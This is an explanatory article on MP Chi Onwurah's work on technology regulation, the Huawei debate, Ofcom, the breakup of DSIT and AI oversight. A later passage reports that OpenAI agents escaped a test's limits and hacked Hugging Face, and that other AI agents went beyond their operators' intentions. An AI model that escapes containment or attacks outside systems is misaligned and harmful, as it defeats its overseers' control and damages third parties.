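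The example is persuasive for warnings, because a phone can receive them all and discard the irrelevant ones. Uber has a harder problem because it has to match a passenger with a driver, so some computer must know roughly where both are. Companies also earn money from the data they collect, which probably explains more of the centralisation than slow broadband does.

A year later, in *The Government is replacing an infatuation with the money-makers*, she called it a myth that technology was above the law and welcomed the European Commission's €2.4 billion fine on Google. The Commission had found that Google favoured its own shopping service in search results. The case supports her and her critics about equally, because a regulator punished the results of an algorithm under ordinary competition law but took almost seven years to do so.

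On 19 June 2019 she raised the Home Office's use of automation in visa processing, calling herself a "tech evangelist" at the start of *2019 Speech on Visa Processing*. The department used a tool that sorted applications by risk, partly by nationality, so that some received closer scrutiny. It dropped the tool in August 2020 after campaigners brought a legal challenge. Around this period she also said that technology could help people whom banks had excluded, but "certainly not using AI without appropriate transparency and regulation", according to PoliticsHome's *AI advances could help empower the financially excluded*.

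Legislation on online safety took even longer. In June 2020 Onwurah pressed Oliver Dowden, the culture secretary, on when the government would introduce its promised law on online harms, and he said it would do so in that session of Parliament. The session ended in 2021 without the law being introduced. The Online Safety Act passed in 2023 and made Ofcom responsible for enforcing it.

### Huawei and the security of the network

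Her telecoms experience was most useful in the argument over Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. In January 2020 the government gave the company a limited role in Britain's 5G networks, although the National Cyber Security Centre classed it as a high-risk vendor. On 10 March MPs debated a bill to help operators get broadband into blocks of flats. A group of Conservatives tried to amend it to bar operators that relied on its powers from using high-risk vendors after 2022. Labour's amendments would have kept such vendors out of newly deployed services and made operators publish plans for removing existing equipment.

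Parallel Parliament's *Chi Onwurah debates involving the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport* records Onwurah saying that she was choosing her words carefully. She called Chinese equipment a risk, though not necessarily an unmanageable one, and complained that the government had no plan to manage it. She also said that low prices could make operators dependent on Huawei, which seemed to have the money to underbid its rivals. Its networks were vendor-specific, so an operator that chose it once would find it hard to leave.

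Onwurah said that when she started her career at Nortel, then a world leader, she would have been astonished to learn that Europe would one day need a Chinese vendor to build a network. This overstated the problem, because Nokia and Ericsson still made 5G equipment in Europe.

The government defeated the Conservative amendment by only 24 votes. In July it changed course and ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate cause was new American sanctions on Huawei's chip supply, though ministers had also learned from the narrow vote how hard their first policy would be to defend.

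The Telecommunications (Security) Bill, which followed that November, would let ministers restrict risky vendors and Ofcom police network security. Labour supported it, but Onwurah's speech, in Parallel Parliament, concentrated on what it left out. Ministers could not say what removing Huawei would cost, and outside estimates ran from £6 billion to £18 billion. Ofcom had been a small, light-touch regulator when she joined, and the Bill did not guarantee it the skills or money for national security work. She also thought the accompanying plan to attract more suppliers did too little for British ones. She called it "an effective Scandinavian industrial strategy" because it mostly created openings for Nokia and Ericsson. The Bill became law in 2021.

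That year she also worked on the bill creating the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research. Labour wanted the agency to answer freedom of information requests and to concentrate on climate change. The government rejected both proposals.

### Engineers in Parliament, and the 2024 decision

Onwurah told Chakelian she had expected to set her engineering background aside at Westminster, but found it useful. She argued that MPs increasingly make decisions about technology, and that engineers are used to systems in which many parts affect one another, even if society "is not as logical as a circuit board". She gave Else the example of surveillance, saying she knew how light carries data along a fibre and how someone could tap it, whereas many politicians feared technology because they did not understand it.

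Hancock's answer about distributed ledgers is decent evidence for Onwurah's case, and so is her account of how operators become tied to a vendor. But technical knowledge did not settle the Huawei question, because she and the ministers relied on the same security agency and disagreed about how much risk to accept, which is a political judgement.

After Labour won the election of July 2024, Starmer made Sir Patrick Vallance science minister and gave Onwurah no government post. Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the Covid pandemic, was not an MP, so Starmer put him in the House of Lords. Starmer had, in a sense, accepted Onwurah's argument for technical expertise in government. Times Higher Education saw the choice as an attempt to bring experience into a new government, and noted that Onwurah had shadowed the brief for 11 of Labour's 14 years in opposition. By the dates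 in the parliamentary record it was nearer ten, unless her year on the digital economy counts. That September she was elected chair of the science committee.

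## Chair of the Commons science committee since September 2024

After a general election, the parties divide the committee chairs roughly in proportion to their number of MPs, then negotiate in private over which party gets which committee. MPs of all parties then elect each chair by secret ballot. Geddes and Holden Bates (2024), in *Select committee chair elections*, counted 18 chairs for Labour that year. Science was one of them, so only Labour MPs could stand.

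On 11 September 2024 Onwurah defeated Dawn Butler for the chair by 377 votes to 183. Her years as a shadow minister probably helped. Of the chairs elected that month, 52% had front-bench experience in a relevant subject, compared with 37% of all candidates.

In her nomination statement, Onwurah put the links between science, innovation and economic growth first, according to Times Higher Education. She also promised to look at "neglected or underperforming areas of scientific policy", such as diversity in science and engineering, and reproducibility (whether other researchers get the same result when they repeat a study). The committee had published reports on both in 2023 under its previous chair, Greg Clark, so she presumably meant that the government had neglected them.

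### What the chair can do

The chair leads a committee that usually has ten other MPs. Together they choose subjects and agree reports, and the government is expected to reply to each report within about two months. The chair runs the hearings, speaks for the committee in public and can write to a minister without waiting for an inquiry.

Onwurah cannot issue a report that most members oppose, and she votes only to break a tie. The government can reject the committee's recommendations, so the committee's influence depends on good evidence and on making it embarrassing to refuse to answer.

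The political scientists Geddes and Holden Bates describe two styles of chair. "Catalysts" work closely with their members to influence policy, while "chieftains" pursue their own priorities and try to set the news agenda. Onwurah's public letters to ministers fit the second style better, although her members do much of the questioning at hearings. Geddes and Holden Bates also noted that some MPs use the role of chair to restart a ministerial career, and named her as one to watch. She was still chair in November 2026, four months after Andy Burnham became prime minister.

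In December 2024 the committee asked the public what it should investigate. It received more than 300 responses, and the clearest themes were AI, health systems and science skills, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *What should MPs put under the microscope* (2026). Several researchers then pitched their ideas to the MPs in person, which led to an inquiry into low-energy computing. The responses came from a few hundred volunteers, so the exercise was more useful as a source of ideas than as a measure of public opinion.

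### Misinformation and the Online Safety Act

The riots of summer 2024 prompted one of the committee's early inquiries. After the murder of three girls in Southport, false claims about the killer's identity spread on social media, and crowds attacked mosques and hotels that housed asylum seekers. The committee examined how far recommender algorithms, which choose the posts each user sees, had helped the claims spread, and whether the Online Safety Act would have made a difference.

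Onwurah put some of these questions to Ofcom's chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, on 20 May 2025. The transcript, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), begins with Onwurah declaring that she used to work for Ofcom. She added that its first chair had wanted nothing to do with regulating the internet.

Her most precise questions were about how the Act works. A company first assesses the risks on its service. Ofcom publishes codes of practice that list measures against particular harms, and the law treats a company that takes those measures as having met its duty. Onwurah saw that if the code has no measure on recommender algorithms, for example, a company might comply without doing anything about them.

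Dawes replied that the risk assessment fills the gap, because Ofcom will ask what a company plans to do about any risk the company has listed. Onwurah pointed out that the company has to list the risk first. Dawes said that Ofcom could also find risks through its own monitoring and add new measures to the codes. This is reasonable, but it relies on Ofcom noticing what a company has left out, and Ofcom had only 60 to 70 people supervising about 50 companies.

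Misinformation is even harder for Ofcom to regulate, because the Act does not name it as a harm. Some false messages are illegal, for instance when the sender knows they are false and intends to cause harm, but someone who passes on a false rumour in good faith commits no offence. Onwurah said a minister had given the committee the impression that Ofcom could regulate misinformation. Eighteen months after Parliament passed the Act, the government and Ofcom therefore seemed to disagree about what it covered.

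The committee published its report in July 2025, a month after Onwurah became a dame in the King's Birthday Honours. It concluded that the Act would have done little to stop the misinformation behind the riots, even if it had been fully in force. The social media companies had told the committee that they would have done nothing differently under the Act. Dawes disagreed, saying that illegal content had circulated and that companies with emergency plans had coped better. Both views can be right, since the Act covers posts that incite violence but not most of the rumours that made people angry.

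The committee also wanted legislation to bring generative AI services under rules similar to those for other high-risk platforms. In its reply that autumn, the government said the Act already covered AI-generated content, and it declined to promise a new law.

Exactly a year after the session with Dawes, Onwurah questioned Sir Ian Cheshire, the government's preferred candidate to chair Ofcom. After such a hearing, a committee can publish its opinion of the candidate, but ministers may ignore it. Ofcom had regulated Cheshire at BT and then as chair of Channel 4, and he credited it with making the spread of fibre possible. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Onwurah asked whether Ofcom had become too big to manage, because it had taken on post, the BBC, online safety and data centres since she worked there. Cheshire answered that it had 1,700 staff,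 compared with more than 4,000 at the financial regulator, and that separate teams could each know their own industry well.

Onwurah was more concerned about political support. The other two finalists were current or former politicians, and Cheshire was not. Her experience at Ofcom had taught her that an independent regulator could not take on an industry's giants without political will behind it. Cheshire said he had learned how Whitehall worked in over ten years of advisory roles there. He also said people had described Ofcom to him as "timid and too lawyerly".

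Onwurah then asked, on behalf of women's groups, young people and constituents, whether Ofcom would "take on the big tech bros" under Cheshire, and he said yes. Her colleague Emily Darlington tested that promise more closely by raising Ofcom's staffing. By Darlington's count, 450 of its 1,800 staff worked on online safety, but only 70 to 80 of those worked on compliance and enforcement, or about 4% of the organisation. Cheshire agreed that Ofcom should be more proactive, but would not commit to a different balance before he had seen its strategy.

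### Data breaches, research costs and American suppliers

In July 2025 the public learned that the government had leaked the personal details of Afghans who had applied to resettle in Britain. The committee then discovered that the Cabinet Office had commissioned an internal review of serious public-sector data breaches in 2023. The government published the findings in August 2025 only after Onwurah asked for them, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence session* (2025). The review had examined 11 breaches and made 14 recommendations, two of which the government had yet to carry out. In October the committee questioned the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, about the Afghan leak.

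This was one of her clearest successes as chair, though circumstances helped her. The document already existed, and ministers would have found it hard to defend keeping it secret during a scandal about data.

She used the same method on research budgets. The Science and Technology Facilities Council, which funds astronomy and particle physics and runs large national laboratories, was under pressure from rising costs. Its head gave evidence to the committee on 4 March 2026. Eight days later Onwurah sent further questions to the head of its parent body and to Lord Vallance, who held the ministerial job she had missed out on. Chapman and Vallance (2026) replied within a week in *UKRI and DSIT respond to Select Committee letter*.

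That same month she secured a debate on technology sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. In a follow-up letter, Onwurah asked whether the government would start measuring how much of the infrastructure behind public services relied on foreign cloud companies, and what guidance encouraged departments to buy "sovereign AI". Kanishka Narayan (2026), then a junior minister at the science and technology department (DSIT), replied on 15 April that the topic was "complex and multifaceted" and offered to discuss it with her.

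Her committee's report on digital government went further, finding that public services depended heavily on a few American suppliers and that this kept British alternatives from developing. When Microsoft's Outlook email service failed in November 2026, Onwurah raised this dependence again in the Science and Technology Committee's *Committee Chair comments on ongoing Microsoft Outlook outages* (2026). She said that the government, in its response to the report, could not tell the committee how much it spent on IT or which companies it paid.

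That admission supports her argument more strongly than the outage does. A British email service can fail too, so switching to one would not by itself make public services more reliable. Having several suppliers and being able to move between them would help, whatever their nationality. But if the government does not know what it buys from each supplier, it can hardly judge whether it is locked in to one, a risk she had warned about over Huawei.

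### The abolition of DSIT

In July 2026, soon after Burnham took office, the government announced that it would abolish DSIT and divide its work among the Cabinet Office, the culture department and an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST).

By early August the committee was asking to be told as soon as possible where each part of DSIT would go, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026). Onwurah's immediate objection, reported in Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026), was that the media had reported how departments would divide the teams but this "remains unconfirmed" by ministers.

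A science department gives research its own representative in Cabinet, but a business department may be better placed to turn research into companies and exports, which was Onwurah's first priority as chair. Splitting DSIT three ways weakens the argument for a business department, because some of the technology policy that companies need to follow is now handled elsewhere.

The committee held a hearing on the change on 15 September. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026) lists six witnesses, including Sir Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, and specialists in government, AI and start-up companies. The subjects included a new AI taskforce and the future of UKRI, the main public funder of research. No minister was on the list, so the MPs could not press the government for commitments at the hearing.

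By then the committee was also losing its department. A departmental select committee examines the spending, administration and policy of one department and its public bodies. According to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026), the Commons would give scrutiny of BIST to a renamed business committee under the Labour MP Liam Byrne. Onwurah's committee would become the Science and Technology Committee, with a formal remit covering only the Government Office for Science, a small body that supports the chief scientific adviser. Burnham had also cut the number of Cabinet committees from 12 to seven, and none of the remaining committees had a specific brief for science or technology.

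The new remit is less restrictive than it sounds. The committee had the same remit before DSIT was created in 2023, and in 2021 it published a major report with the health committee on the response to Covid. It has continued to work broadly, and on 17 November 2026 it took evidence on research funding, which goes far beyond the Government Office for Science.

### AI companies and the chair of ARIA

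Onwurah made her most direct intervention on AI safety during the reorganisation. That July, OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 4 September she wrote to Narayan, who was by then minister for AI and attending Cabinet. The House of Commons published the letter as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

She asked what the incident meant for Britain's AI safety rules, whether companies had to report such events, and how confident the government was in their testing before release. She also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether ministers were considering legal requirements. She did not call for a law in the letter, but her questions about reporting and testing pointed to possible weaknesses in voluntary commitments. A company that investigates its own failures can leave out embarrassing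 details, and without a duty to report, the government may not know about an incident at all.

Three days later, Narayan gave the Commons a statement titled *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). He acknowledged several incidents over the summer in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended, including one at the government's AI Security Institute. He also cited the institute's finding that the length of computer-security tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, about a fivefold increase each year. But he put equal weight on Britain's chance to develop and benefit from advanced AI, and said that taking this chance required confidence in the technology.

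The second half of Onwurah's letter was about ARIA, the research agency whose founding law she had worked on in opposition. Its chair, Matt Clifford, had appeared before her committee in September 2025. He had since accepted what she called a global lobbying role at the AI company Anthropic and intended to keep his public post. She called this "a clear conflict of interest", because much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. She asked what checks officials had made and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by his staying out of certain decisions.

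Clifford resigned as ARIA's chair on 6 September, two days after her letter. She may have added to the pressure on him, but the press had been covering the appointment since 2 September, and he said only that he did not want to distract from ARIA's work.

Chris McDonald (2026), the science minister, answered her on 18 September. Officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford was to withdraw from decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and could not use ARIA's information to help the company. McDonald let him stay until 6 November under stricter terms. Until then, ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight.

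The reply explained the process clearly but did not directly answer her best question, which was when a conflict would be too great to manage. A board member with a small outside interest can leave the room when it comes up, but a chair who works for a leading AI company would have to leave often or take part in decisions that affect that company's competitors. Ministers could fairly respond that many people who understand frontier AI have ties to the companies building it. McDonald asked officials to look at strengthening the department's rules, and left the questions on AI safety for Narayan to answer separately.

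### Who scrutinises AI now

Byrne had also written to the government about Clifford on 7 September, asking many of the same questions. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), he complained that BIST had not told his committee about the resignation and asked for updates on the search for a successor. McDonald still answered Onwurah in full, but Byrne now has the stronger formal claim to examine ARIA.

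The same thing happened with AI safety. On 13 October Byrne's committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then questioned both companies, along with Meta and Google DeepMind. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) announced a long-term inquiry the next day. The inquiry's first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), followed on 18 November. The gaps it identified included the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of legal powers to inspect AI models, which closely match two of the concerns that Onwurah, who is not a member of that committee, raised in her September letter.

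The government's position was changing too. Narayan (2026) told Byrne on 23 September that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In early October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government that could not agree how far its rules should go or which risks they should address. Later that month ministers proposed an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that it would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The proposal partly answers Onwurah's question, since ministers would hardly need such powers if they thought voluntary commitments were enough.

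Responsibility for AI is now harder to follow. Narayan works in the Cabinet Office, BIST sponsors ARIA, and the culture department is responsible for online safety. In October, even the chair of the culture committee, Dame Caroline Dinenage, had to ask which minister was in charge of AI and copyright, in a letter published by the House of Commons as *AI and copyright* (2026). An inquiry into one AI product could easily involve all three departments, each of which answers mainly to a different committee.

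Onwurah's committee could be useful here because it can look across departments, but she will depend more on the cooperation of other chairs. Chairs have cooperated before. She sat in when the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned Narayan about AI regulation in February 2026, and Byrne and Dinenage both joined her hearing with Cheshire. As a chair, she also sits on the Liaison Committee, which brings the select committee chairs together and questions the prime minister. Burnham sent that committee a letter about AI on 30 November, published as *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).
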